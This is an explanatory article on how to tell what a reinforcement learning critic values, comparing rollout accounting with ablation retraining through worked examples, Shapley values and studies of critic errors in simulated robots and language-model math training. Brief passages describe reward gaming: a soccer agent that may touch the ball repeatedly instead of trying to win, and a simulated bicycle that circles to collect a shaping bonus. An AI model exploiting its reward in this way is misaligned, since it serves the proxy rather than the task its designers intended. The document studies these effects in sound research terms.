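# Two tests of what a reinforcement learning critic values: counting rewards in rollouts, and retraining with one reward removed

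## What a critic is and how the two tests work

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a conversation, and receives numbers called rewards for its actions. Many agents contain a critic, a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs a single number, its estimate of the total reward still to come. Training algorithms use this estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Researchers also read it as a sign of what training has made valuable, but because it is a total, it does not show which rewards went into it.

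Two tests can help show what a critic values. In rollout accounting, a researcher runs the agent many times from the same situation and tallies the rewards it collects. In ablation retraining, the researcher removes one reward, trains new agents without it and looks at how the critic's estimates change.

### States, rewards and values

A state is a description of the environment at one moment that contains everything relevant to what happens next. Schubert (2022) gives the example of a chess position in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*. A camera image usually leaves out some of this information, because one frame rarely shows which way things are moving. In that case, the agent receives an observation and does not see the full state.

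The policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, it assigns a probability to each possible action. One run from a starting state to an ending, such as a win or a crash, is an episode. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that is two steps off counts as 0.81. The true value of a state s under a policy π is then

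V^π(s) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over runs of π that start in s,

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. This value depends on the policy as well as the state. A spot beside a cliff is worth a lot to a policy that walks away safely and very little to one that stumbles. The critic's output, V̂(s), is an estimate of V^π(s) and may be wrong.

The reward is often a sum of several terms. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists the terms in Lunar Lander, a standard test environment where the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. Four of them are a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing and a penalty for each of two kinds of engine use. The other five are shaping rewards, which are small rewards that guide the learner. The agent receives them for staying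 upright, moving towards the centre of the pad, keeping its velocity low, touching down with the left leg and touching down with the right leg. Each of these nine terms is a reward source.

The source of a high value can matter a good deal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer agent whose designers reward it for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win. Its critic could give a high estimate near the ball whether the agent is trying to win or just to touch the ball.

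### How the critic learns, and what gets lost

One way to train a critic is to wait until an episode ends, add up the discounted rewards and move the estimate towards the total. Many algorithms don't wait. They use bootstrapping, which means training the estimate on the immediate reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state. If the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, the update is

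V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + η[r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)],

where the learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. If s′ ends the episode, the code counts V̂(s′) as zero.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this process with a small example. Three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, lie in a row with a goal beyond s₃. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The discount is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and η = 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the new target. Each action in a state has its own estimate, and the figures below are for moving towards the goal, which is the best action in every state.

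| After episode | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode the agent reaches the goal from s₃, and the estimate for s₃ becomes 1. The estimates for the earlier states stay at 0, because the estimate for each next state was still 0 when the agent passed through. In the second episode the target for s₂ is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third episode the target for s₁ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

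The agent received no reward on leaving s₁, so that last update was based only on the estimate of 0.9 for s₂. The resulting estimate for s₁ doesn't show where the reward came from or when it arrives. If the designer had built the goal's reward from two sources, 1.5 for a coin and −0.5 for fuel, every figure in the table would be the same. The estimate for s₁ would also be 0.81 if leaving s₁ gave a reward of 0.81 at once and no reward followed.

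*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same point with a drone that can go down to pick up four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a single treasure chest worth 4 points. With γ = 0.95, the coin route has a value of 3.52 and the chest route 3.26. These values are close, although the first comes from a run of small early rewards and the second from a single late one. Towers and colleagues prove that a list of expected rewards, one for each future step, adds up to the ordinary value. The list cannot be recovered from that total.

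*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, from the philosophical and neuroscientific literature, describes learned values as sums over dissimilar aims such as nourishment and safety, which let an agent compare options on one scale. But learning values directly from prediction errors discards information about the specific outcomes of actions, as *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* notes in discussing how humans and other animals learn to choose. A designer can keep the sources of value separate by giving the network an output for each, called a component critic, but an ordinary critic has only one output.

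### Rollout accounting

A rollout is one run of the current policy from a chosen state to the end of the episode or to a fixed horizon.

1. Choose a state s and record the critic's output V̂(s).
2. Reset the simulator to s. This means the full state, including velocities and anything else that the observation leaves out.
3. Freeze the policy, so that it no longer learns, and run it N times from s with fresh randomness each time.
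4. At every step, log the reward from each source separately.
5. Multiply each logged reward by γ once for every step since s, and add up the results source by source.
6. Average over the N runs. The average for source k is its collected share, C_k(s).
7. Add up the shares and subtract the sum from V̂(s). What remains is the residual, e(s).

Statisticians call this kind of averaging Monte Carlo estimation. Because the reward is a sum of sources, the true shares add up to V^π(s) for any policy. The tally for one state doesn't use estimates for other states, so it isn't affected by errors that bootstrapping has spread between states in the critic.

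Suppose the drone's policy takes the coin route in 90% of runs and the chest route in 10%. The coins' collected share is 0.9 × 3.52 = 3.17 and the chest's is 0.1 × 3.26 = 0.33, for a total of 3.50. If the critic's output at the starting point is 3.60, the residual is 0.10. That could come from an error in the critic, from chance if N is small, or from a difference between how the researcher and the training code counted rewards.

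### Ablation retraining

The other test changes the training instead of watching its product.

1. Choose a source k to remove and a set of states on which to compare the critics.
2. Set source k to zero in the training reward. Keep everything else the same: the other sources, the network, the algorithm and the amount of training.
3. Train new agents from scratch on this reduced reward, with several training seeds. A seed fixes the random choices of a run, so two seeds give two different agents from the same recipe.
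4. Train agents on the full reward in the same way, with as many seeds.
5. Evaluate both sets of critics on the chosen states and average each set over its seeds.
6. Subtract. The value for the full-reward agents minus the value for the agents trained without source k is the ablation difference, D_k(s).

The retraining test uses several seeds because reinforcement learning runs vary widely even when the training setup stays the same. With only one agent trained with the reward and one without it, a researcher could not tell the effect of removing the reward from random variation between runs. The choice of states also matters, because the retrained agents' critics are extrapolating on any state those agents never came near during training.

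Retraining can also change the agent's behavior, so D_k(s) can differ from the collected share C_k(s) even when both are accurate. MacGlashan and colleagues define an ideal version of this removal for decisions rather than values, which compares the best policy for the full reward with the best policy for the reward without component i. To save computation, they then use an approximation that doesn't require training a new policy.

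### Matching the critic's bookkeeping

Comparing a reward count with V̂(s) makes sense only if the count includes the same rewards as the critic's training target and combines them in the same way. Several settings in the training code can make the comparison invalid.

The discount is the simplest of these. In the three-state chain, s₁ has a value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9, 1 at γ = 1, and 0 at γ = 0. At γ = 0.9, a researcher who forgot to discount would count a total reward of 1 from s₁ and report a residual of −0.19 for a perfect critic.

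Cutting rollouts short can cause larger errors. If an agent earns 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, but rollouts that stop after 100 steps give a discounted total of only 63.4. Many environments impose a time limit, and the rollouts should match how the training code handles it. If the code treats the last state as a real ending, the rollouts should stop at the same limit, counted from the start of the episode and not from s. If the code bootstraps from the last state as though the episode continued, the rollouts have to continue until the episode truly ends or γ^t becomes negligible.

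Clipping limits every reward to a fixed range, often −1 to 1. In the drone example, it would reduce the chest's reward from 4 points to 1 and the value of the chest route from 3.26 to 0.81. The tally must use the clipped rewards, which is difficult when the code clips the sum of the sources. If two sources each give 1 at the same step, the critic's target contains only 1 for that step, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them.

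Normalisation divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, so the researcher has to divide the raw tally by the same number before comparing it with V̂(s). If the code also subtracts a mean, that constant counts as a separate source of reward. In ablation retraining, removing a source can change the spread, so the two sets of critics may predict value in different units. The researcher has to convert both sets of predictions back to raw reward units before subtracting one from the other.

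Some rewards never appear in the environment's reward log. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its policy random (the entropy bonus). In MacGlashan and colleagues' version, the critic's target includes the term −α log π(a′|s′), where π(a′|s′) is the probability of the next action and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 0.2, an action with probability 0.1 gets a bonus of about 0.46. MacGlashan and colleagues treat the bonus as one more reward component, and the researcher should include it in the tally. The algorithm's critic scores a state together with an action, so the researcher must fix the first action or average over it. The rollouts must sample actions from the policy, because always taking the most likely action amounts to a different policy with a different true value.

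Language-model training often has a similar hidden term. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action. Many recipes include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward, the critic learns to predict it, so the tally should include it as a source, usually with a negative share. Some code puts the penalty in the policy's loss function instead. The critic's target then doesn't include it, and counting it would create a false residual.

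### Three questions about one number

The question "What does this critic value?" can mean at least three things, which the soccer example helps to separate. Suppose the soccer agent's critic gives a high estimate whenever the agent has the ball at its feet.

A researcher may want to know how much reward the policy collects from goals and how much from touching the ball, starting from a given state. The answer depends on the current policy and environment, not on the critic.

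A separate question is which rewards caused the critic to learn its estimate. A reward may have strongly influenced training even if the finished agent rarely or never receives it. The touch bonus, for example, may have brought a clumsy early agent to the ball often enough to discover goals, even if the finished agent hardly collects it. Similarly, a lander that no longer crashes collects no crash penalty, but the penalty may have shaped how it flies.

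Another question is which features of the observation the trained critic responds to. It may respond to the ball, or to a mark on the pitch that happened to be in view whenever the agent scored. One can't tell which from the rewards, so one has to change the input and see how the output changes. Towers and colleagues describe an earlier technique of this kind for policies, which adds noise to one region of an image, measures how much the policy's output changes and draws the result as a saliency map. They note that such a map shows a region's importance for all future rewards taken together.

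## A worked example in which both tests are exact and still disagree

Three small problems show how the collected share C_k(s) and the ablation difference D_k(s) can differ even when both are exact. None of the problems uses discounting (γ = 1). Every agent follows the best policy for the reward it trained on, and every critic outputs the true value, so every residual is zero.

### Two rewards that can replace each other

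From state s, the agent can take reward A, worth 10, or reward B, worth 9. Either choice ends the episode. The best policy takes A, so the value of s is 10. Every rollout collects 10 from A and nothing from B, so C_A = 10 and C_B = 0.

An agent retrained without A takes B, and its critic outputs 9. The value falls from 10 to 9, so D_A = 1. An agent retrained without B still takes A, so D_B = 0. A's contribution is 10 in the rollout test and 1 in the retraining test, and more data would not bring the two figures closer. A and B are substitutes, and B makes up for most of the loss of A. The two ablation differences add up to 1, although the original value is 10.

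### Two rewards that need each other

This time A and B are both behind a door, and opening it gives a reward of −12. An agent that opens the door collects both, for a total of 10 + 9 − 12 = 7. An agent that stays outside gets 0, so the best policy is to open the door. The collected shares are 10 for A, 9 for B and −12 for the door.

Without A, going in would return 9 − 12 = −3, so the retrained agent stays outside, the value is 0, and D_A = 7. Without B, going in would return −2, so the agent also stays outside and D_B = 7. A and B are complements, because each is worth collecting only when the other is there. A researcher who treated the ablation differences as shares would assign 7 points to each, for a total of 14, twice the value of the state. Removing the door's penalty raises the value from 7 to 19, so its ablation difference is −12, the same as its share.

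### A reward that raises the value and leaves the policy alone

The last problem contains a shaping reward. The agent stands in a corridor, four steps from an exit on the right that pays 10. One step to its left is another exit, which pays 6. The designer gives each position a number called a potential, Φ. It is −4 at the start and rises by 1 with each step to the right, and it is 0 once the episode has ended, through either exit. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives an extra reward of

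F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each of the four steps to the right therefore gives a shaping reward of 1, for a total of 4. The single step to the left exit gives 0 − (−4) = 4. If the agent wanders back and forth first, the gains and losses cancel, so it collects 4 from shaping on every route out of the corridor. This makes the right exit worth 14 and the left exit 10. Without shaping they would be worth 10 and 6, so the agent goes right in both cases.

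Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can lead to a worse policy in some environments, unless one assumes more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that shaping changes the value of s by −Φ(s) under any policy, provided that the episode is undiscounted and the potential is 0 at its end. In the corridor, this change is +4.

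Both tests correctly find that shaping contributes 4 to the value. Rollouts collect 4 from it, and retraining without it lowers the value from 14 to 10. But shaping doesn't account for 4/14 of the agent's motivation, because it doesn't affect which exit the agent picks. MacGlashan and colleagues give a milder example, in which a reward component contributes a large value but barely affects the agent's decision, because the agent receives much of that value whatever it does.

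*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that keep a table of estimates, one for each action in each state. One learner receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its estimates start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates throughout. If they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most agents of this type do, they also choose with identical probabilities. At the start of the corridor, two such learners could end up with highest estimates of 14 and 10 and never differ in what they do.

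### Where the difference comes from

Call the original policy π and the policy retrained without source k π₋ₖ. Let W(π) be the reward that π collects from s from all the sources except k. Then

- the value for the original agent is C_k + W(π);
- the value for the retrained agent is W(π₋ₖ), because source k no longer pays anything;
- the ablation difference is D_k = C_k + W(π) − W(π₋ₖ).

The re-optimisation gain, U_k = W(π₋ₖ) − W(π), is how much more of the remaining reward the retrained policy collects. Putting it into the last line gives

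D_k = C_k − U_k.

| Problem | Source | C_k | U_k | D_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complements | A | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| | B | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| | Door | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Shaping | Exits | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| | Shaping | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first problem, the original policy collects nothing from B and the retrained one collects 9, so U_A = 9. In the second, the original policy would earn −3 without A's reward. The retrained policy avoids that loss by staying outside, a gain of 3.

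If the retrained policy is optimal, it collects at least as much of the remaining reward as the original policy does, so U_k can't be negative and D_k can't be larger than C_k. If the original policy is optimal too, D_k also has a lower limit. Under the full reward, π does at least as well as π₋ₖ, so D_k is at least as large as the amount of source k that π₋ₖ would happen to collect if that reward were put back. For A in the first problem, the two limits are 0 and 10, which allow a D_A of 1.

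The collected share also measures how fast the best value starts to fall when a reward is scaled down. Suppose the designer multiplies A by a weight w and lets the agent adapt. In the first problem the best value is then the larger of 10w and 9. Reducing w from 1 to 0.95 lowers it by 0.5, which is 5% of A's share. The value keeps falling at this rate until w reaches 0.9, where the agent switches to B, and after that it stays at 9. C_A is the slope at the start and D_A is the whole drop. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that the best achievable value is a convex function of the reward weights, meaning that its graph can bend upwards but never downwards. A drop that begins with slope C_k can therefore level off on the way to w = 0 but can't get steeper.

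The two tests measure different quantities, so 10 and 1 are both correct. The 10 is how much of the current policy's reward comes from A, and the 1 is how much less reward an agent would get if it had been trained without A. MacGlashan and colleagues list this difference among the limitations of their component critics, which predict what to expect under the learned policy, not what would happen if the rewards were changed and the agent retrained.

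### Shaping that does change the policy

Klassen's slides include a bicycle problem that is a harder test of the identity. Four positions lie in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal but subtracts nothing for a move back. One move forward and one back now give 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards a goal and not punished for driving away, circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based reward would subtract the 3 on each return move, so the loop would give −2.

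The bicycle starts at the first position, and the episode stops after 200 moves so that the values are finite. The best policy goes back and forth 98 times, then rides to the goal and enters it on the last move. Its 101 forward moves between positions earn a total bonus of 303. The penalty for moving totals 199 and the goal reward is 100, so the value is 204. An agent trained without the bonus rides straight to the goal, for a value of 97.

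The bonus has a collected share of 303 and an ablation difference of 204 − 97 = 107. The gap comes from wasted time. Excluding the bonus, the circling policy earns 100 − 199 = −99 and the direct policy earns 97, so U = 97 − (−99) = 196, and 303 − 196 = 107. With potential-based shaping, U is always zero for optimal policies. A large U for a shaping reward suggests that the reward has pulled the policy away from the task, which neither C_k nor D_k would show alone.

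### When training or the critic falls short

Real agents are rarely optimal, and when they aren't, U_k can be negative. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to first reach the goal. Shaping is often added to prevent this. Suppose that in the corridor an agent trained without shaping finds only the left exit and earns 6. The ablation difference for shaping is now 14 − 6 = 8, twice its share of 4. U is 6 − 10 = −4, and the share minus U is 4 − (−4) = 8. The extra 4 points come from shaping helping the agent learn, which a rollout of the finished policy cannot measure.

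The critics bring in further errors. Ablation retraining subtracts one critic's output from another's, and both outputs may be off. If e(s) is the residual of the original critic and e₋ₖ(s) that of the retrained one, each against the exact shares of its own policy, then

estimated D_k = C_k − U_k + e(s) − e₋ₖ(s).

In the first problem, suppose the original critic is 1.5 too high and the critic trained without A is 0.5 too low. Their outputs are 11.5 and 8.5, so the estimated D_A is 3, but the true figure is 1. If both critics were 1.5 too high, the errors would cancel and the estimate would be correct. Averaging over training seeds removes errors that vary at random from seed to seed, but not a bias that all the full-reward critics have and the critics trained without A lack.

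Rollout accounting is less vulnerable to this problem because the same faulty critic leaves the share of A at 10, and its error of 1.5 shows up separately as the residual. A researcher who has the retrained agents can get the same protection by running rollouts from them too and comparing the tallies instead of the critics' outputs. The tallies also give U_k directly. Finding out whether errors of 1.5 on a value of 10 are typical requires measuring trained critics, and the noise in each average depends on the number of runs.

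### Averaging over every combination of rewards

Removing one source at a time fails when sources can substitute for each other. The same problem occurs when valuing individual pieces of training data. *Data Shapley* (2019) calls the method leave-one-out and says it doesn't meet basic conditions for a fair valuation. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the data fall into groups and any one example is enough to cover its group. Once each group has at least two examples, leave-one-out gives every example a value of zero. The analogue here is a state with two exits that each give a reward of 10. Removing either reward leaves the state's value unchanged, so both ablation differences are zero, and the collected shares depend on how the policy breaks the tie.

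A standard remedy is the Shapley value, from the branch of game theory that studies how to divide a joint payoff. Imagine that the sources join the training reward one by one. Each time, note how much the new arrival raises the value that a fully trained agent could reach. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. In symbols, with v(S) for the best value of s when only the sources in S pay,

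φ_k = the average, over all orderings, of v(sources before k, and k) − v(sources before k).

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) lists the four conditions that only this formula satisfies. The shares add up to the total. Sources that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares, and a source that never contributes gets nothing. When two games are added together, each source's shares are added too. The paper's example is a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority of the 100. Any two parties can pass a law, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Leave-one-out would give all three parties zero, because whichever party is removed, the other two still have a majority.

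For the substitutes, A adds 10 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after B, so φ_A = 5.5. B adds 9 or 0, so φ_B = 4.5. For the complements there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Door adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, door | 10 | 9 | −12 |
| A, door, B | 10 | 7 | −10 |
| B, A, door | 10 | 9 | −12 |
| B, door, A | 7 | 9 | −9 |
| Door, A, B | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Door, B, A | 7 | 0 | 0 |
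| Average | 7.33 | 6.83 | −7.17 |

The averages add up to 7, the value of the state, which is an improvement on the ablation differences of 7, 7 and −12. But the result depends on what the researcher counts as a source. If the door's penalty is a fixed part of the environment that no one would remove, only A and B count as sources, and each gets 3.5. For the corridor, the Shapley values are 10 and 4, the same as in both other tests. Averaging can't help there, because the shaping reward adds 4 to every combination.

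It is also debatable whether B should get 4.5 in the first problem. The agent never collects B, and removing B changes nothing. The 4.5 reflects what B would be worth to an agent trained without A, which may never exist. Duplicates cause a related problem, which *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) raises for data: someone who copies a dataset gets the same share of its value as the people who made it. If the first problem had a third exit with a reward of 10, the same as A's, A's Shapley value would drop from 5.5 to 3.5 and B's from 4.5 to 3, even though the agent's value would still be 10.

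Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly applied Shapley values to the features of a state rather than to sources of reward. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show why it matters whether the policy may change. Their agent plays noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent and always draws, so the value of every position is 0. Applying Shapley values to the value function therefore gives all nine squares a contribution of zero, even in a position where two of the opponent's marks show the agent where it must block. Hiding those marks would make the agent play worse, but the calculation holds its policy fixed. Likewise, if v(S) held the policy fixed and added up its rewards from the sources in S, each source k would add its collected share C_k in every order, so its Shapley value would be C_k.

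If the policy can change, the researcher has to train an agent for every combination of sources, and K sources have 2^K combinations. Beechey and colleagues note that the first Shapley methods for ordinary prediction models retrained the model for every subset of features, which is infeasible when there are many features. Lunar Lander's nine sources have 512 combinations. The empty combination needs no training, so with five seeds for each of the others, the researcher has to train 2,555 agents, compared with 50 when removing one source at a time. Sampling 20 orders of the nine sources at random reduces this to at most 161 combinations, or 805 agents. A researcher who doesn't want to rely on the agents' critics also has to run rollouts for each agent. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) notes that an environment with chance events requires several episodes for every contribution in the average.

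## Critics checked against their own rollouts: simulated robots and language models

Several research groups have run trained agents from chosen states, averaged the total reward and compared it with the critic's output. Some of the critics had much larger errors than the one in the earlier example, which was off by 1.5 on a value of 10. The researchers didn't split the reward by source, so their results give the residual e(s) but not the collected shares.

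### A walking robot

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking forward without falling. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained agents on it with PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Both algorithms train a policy alongside a critic and limit how much the policy can change in one update.

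The researchers measured the critic's average relative error on data it hadn't trained on. They compared its output with the target it had learned to match and with the returns, meaning the discounted rewards the agent went on to collect. The error was small and stable against the target but about 50% against the returns.

Both figures can be right, because the target contained the critic's earlier estimates. Ilyas and colleagues used generalised advantage estimation, a common method that averages many bootstrapped targets. The first target uses one real reward and then the critic's estimate, the second uses two real rewards and then the estimate, and so on. A parameter λ sets their weights. At λ = 0 only the first target counts, and at λ = 1 the target is the full return, with no estimate in it. At the study's setting of λ = 0.95, the weighted average is 20 steps of real rewards before the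 estimate.

With γ = 0.99, 20 steps cover a small part of the value. The earlier agent earns 1 at every step forever, so its true value is 100. Real rewards contribute 16.8 to its critic's target, and the rest is 83% of the critic's earlier estimate. If that estimate was 50, the target is 16.8 + 41.6 = 58.4. A critic that still outputs 50 is 14% below its target but 50% below the true value.

The paper's appendix points to a different cause for the walker. On the critic's training data, its error against the returns was also small. If bootstrapping were the cause, those estimates should have been poor too. The critic seems to have learned the returns of states it had seen without learning to predict them for new ones. Chance may account for some of the 50%. If each return came from a single run, random variation in that run counts as error, and a critic that has memorised the random outcomes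 of its training runs will look accurate only on those runs.

Even so, agents trained without a critic earned almost ten times less reward. The basic version of these algorithms subtracts the critic's estimate from the return. Subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the policy's average update the same, so a better estimate only makes the updates less noisy. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that its critic's estimates are accurate.

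### A frozen policy and half a million rollouts

The walker's critic was learning the value of a policy that kept changing. In *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025) tested critics on a fixed policy instead. They trained agents for 100,000 steps on each of five simulated robot tasks, froze the policy and trained new critics for it from random starting weights, with 32 seeds. To get reference values, they drew 256 state-action pairs from stored experience and ran the frozen policy 2,048 times from each pair, for a total of 524,288 rollouts. Averaging 2,048 runs reduces the random error to about 1/45 of the spread between single runs.

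The study trained one group of critics on states that a learned model of the environment generated and that the frozen policy would be likely to visit. It trained the other group only on stored experience, much of it collected by earlier versions of the policy. The first group had lower errors, mainly early in training and most clearly in three of the five tasks. Both groups estimated values for the same frozen policy, so the difference must come from the states they trained on.

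The measurement tests the critic's output combined with the learned model's predictions. Kubo and colleagues used the model to simulate five steps, added up the predicted rewards and then added the critic's estimate for the final state. If γ = 0.99, about 95% of the critic's error in that state carries over to the result, along with any error in the model. Their error measure is also essentially a median, so nearly half of the 256 pairs could have very large errors without affecting it. A critic could therefore score well even if its estimates were poor in the rare states just before a fall.

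### A language model's chance of a correct answer

A language model is easier to reset than a simulated robot, because a researcher only has to feed it the text generated so far. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) used such resets in *VinePPO* to check PPO's critics on mathematics problems. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, and the harder of their two problem sets was MATH, drawn from high-school competitions.

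Each response earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The true value of an unfinished solution is therefore the probability that the model will finish it correctly. The critic began as a copy of the language model, modified to output a single number instead of the next word. It trained on the final reward of each response, without bootstrapping. The KL penalty was in the policy's loss function, so the reward count did not need to include it.

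The researchers divided each solution into reasoning steps, ran 256 continuations from each step and used the fraction of correct answers as the reference value. In one example, the problem defines f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The right approach is to find the x for which f(x) = 4. One solution set out to calculate f(4) instead, and the estimated chance of a correct answer dropped by 0.6 at that step, as an accurate critic's output would too.

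Kazemnejad and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. It often made large errors, giving a high value to a state from which the model almost never succeeded, or a low value to one from which it nearly always did.

The reference value is itself noisy because it is an average over 256 runs. At a true success rate of 0.5, its standard error is √(0.25/256) = 0.031, so the tolerance of 0.05 is only 1.6 standard errors, and a perfect critic would fail the test about 12% of the time. At a success rate of 0.95, the standard error is 0.014 and a perfect critic would almost never fail. Noise could therefore explain at most 12 of the 35 points that the critic lost, and that many only if every state had a success rate of 0.5.

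Most states probably had success rates far from 0.5. VinePPO uses no critic and instead estimates each value by averaging the outcomes of a few fresh continuations, nine by default. Its estimates passed the same test 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine outcomes must be a multiple of 1/9, and the multiples closest to 0.5, 0.44 and 0.56, are both outside the tolerance. Estimates this coarse can pass so often only if most states have a success rate close to 0 or 1, so the critic's 65% comes mainly from these clear-cut cases.

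In a second test, the researchers checked whether the critic could at least rank possible next steps. They sampled five from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the one with the highest reference value. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly. Some of the five steps must have been nearly tied, which makes the test harder for any method, but averaging fresh continuations picked out the best step with high accuracy despite the same ties.

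These errors slowed PPO's training. The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, and the 7B model reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates with VinePPO's fresh continuations.

### How a critic can fit well overall and rank badly

The same critics looked healthy on a standard measure. Explained variance compares the critic's squared errors with how much the true values vary:

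explained variance = 1 − (sum of (V − V̂)²) / (sum of (V − average V)²).

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Against the reference values, PPO's critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues took this as a sign that PPO's weakness didn't come from undertrained critics.

A critic can score that well and still be unable to choose between next steps. For example, suppose there are two problems with five possible next steps each, and the critic has learned only which problem is easy.

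| Problem | True values of the five next steps | Critic's output |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.8 for all five |
| Hard | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2 for all five |

The average value is 0.5. The squared distances from it add up to 1.10, and the critic's squared errors add up to 0.20, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.20/1.10 = 0.82. Within each problem, the critic is no better than chance at picking the best step. Its explained variance is still high because most of the variation is between problems, and the critic predicts that variation well.

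A high aggregate score is therefore not enough to show what a critic values at a particular state. The residual must also be small at that state. A researcher who wants to explain why the critic prefers one continuation to another also needs the difference between their residuals to be small.

### Predictions that stay flat

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness along the length of a single response. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems. As in VinePPO, the only reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the critic was trained on full returns.

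To estimate reference values, Li and colleagues took 64 responses and stopped each one at 19 points, spaced 5% of its length apart. They ran at least 128 continuations from each point and added more, up to 256, until the 95% confidence interval extended no more than 0.04 on either side. The reference values often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes went the other way. They call this value flattening. They chose the responses in their opening illustration because the jumps were large, but a plot of changes between neighbouring points shows the same mismatch, with the critic's changes bunched around zero.

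Part of their explanation is an identity about the critic's loss. Take a response with T states, critic outputs v₁, …, v_T and final reward R, and let v̄ be the average output. Every state has the same target, R, because there is no other reward and no discounting. Split each error into two parts:

v_t − R = (v_t − v̄) + (v̄ − R).

Squaring this gives (v_t − v̄)² + (v̄ − R)² + 2(v_t − v̄)(v̄ − R). The differences v_t − v̄ add up to zero over the response, so the last term vanishes in the average:

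(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)².

The first term on the right measures how far the average output is from the final reward. The second is the variance of the outputs within the response, so the loss penalises a critic for varying its predictions. If a correct response has outputs of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the average is 0.6 and the loss is 0.160 + 0.107 = 0.267. Outputs of 0.6 throughout would reduce the loss to 0.160.

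A critic whose predictions vary can still have a lower loss than a flat one. Suppose that a model has a 0.5 chance of success at the start of a solution, and that its next step is equally likely to raise that chance to 1 or lower it to 0. An accurate critic outputs 0.5 and then 1 in the correct response, and 0.5 and then 0 in the wrong one. Its loss is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125 for each response, compared with 0.25 for a critic that always outputs 0.5. The variance penalty adds 0.0625 to the accurate critic's loss, but its average prediction is closer to the outcome, which reduces the loss by three times as much. This works only because the critic can tell the good step from the bad one. When it can't, any variation in its predictions is noise, and the penalty pushes it towards a constant prediction.

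The other part of the explanation is that neighbouring states in a text differ by only one token. The critic therefore represents them similarly, and training on one moves the prediction for the next in the same direction. In measurements by Li and colleagues, the updates from two positions became less alike as the distance between them grew.

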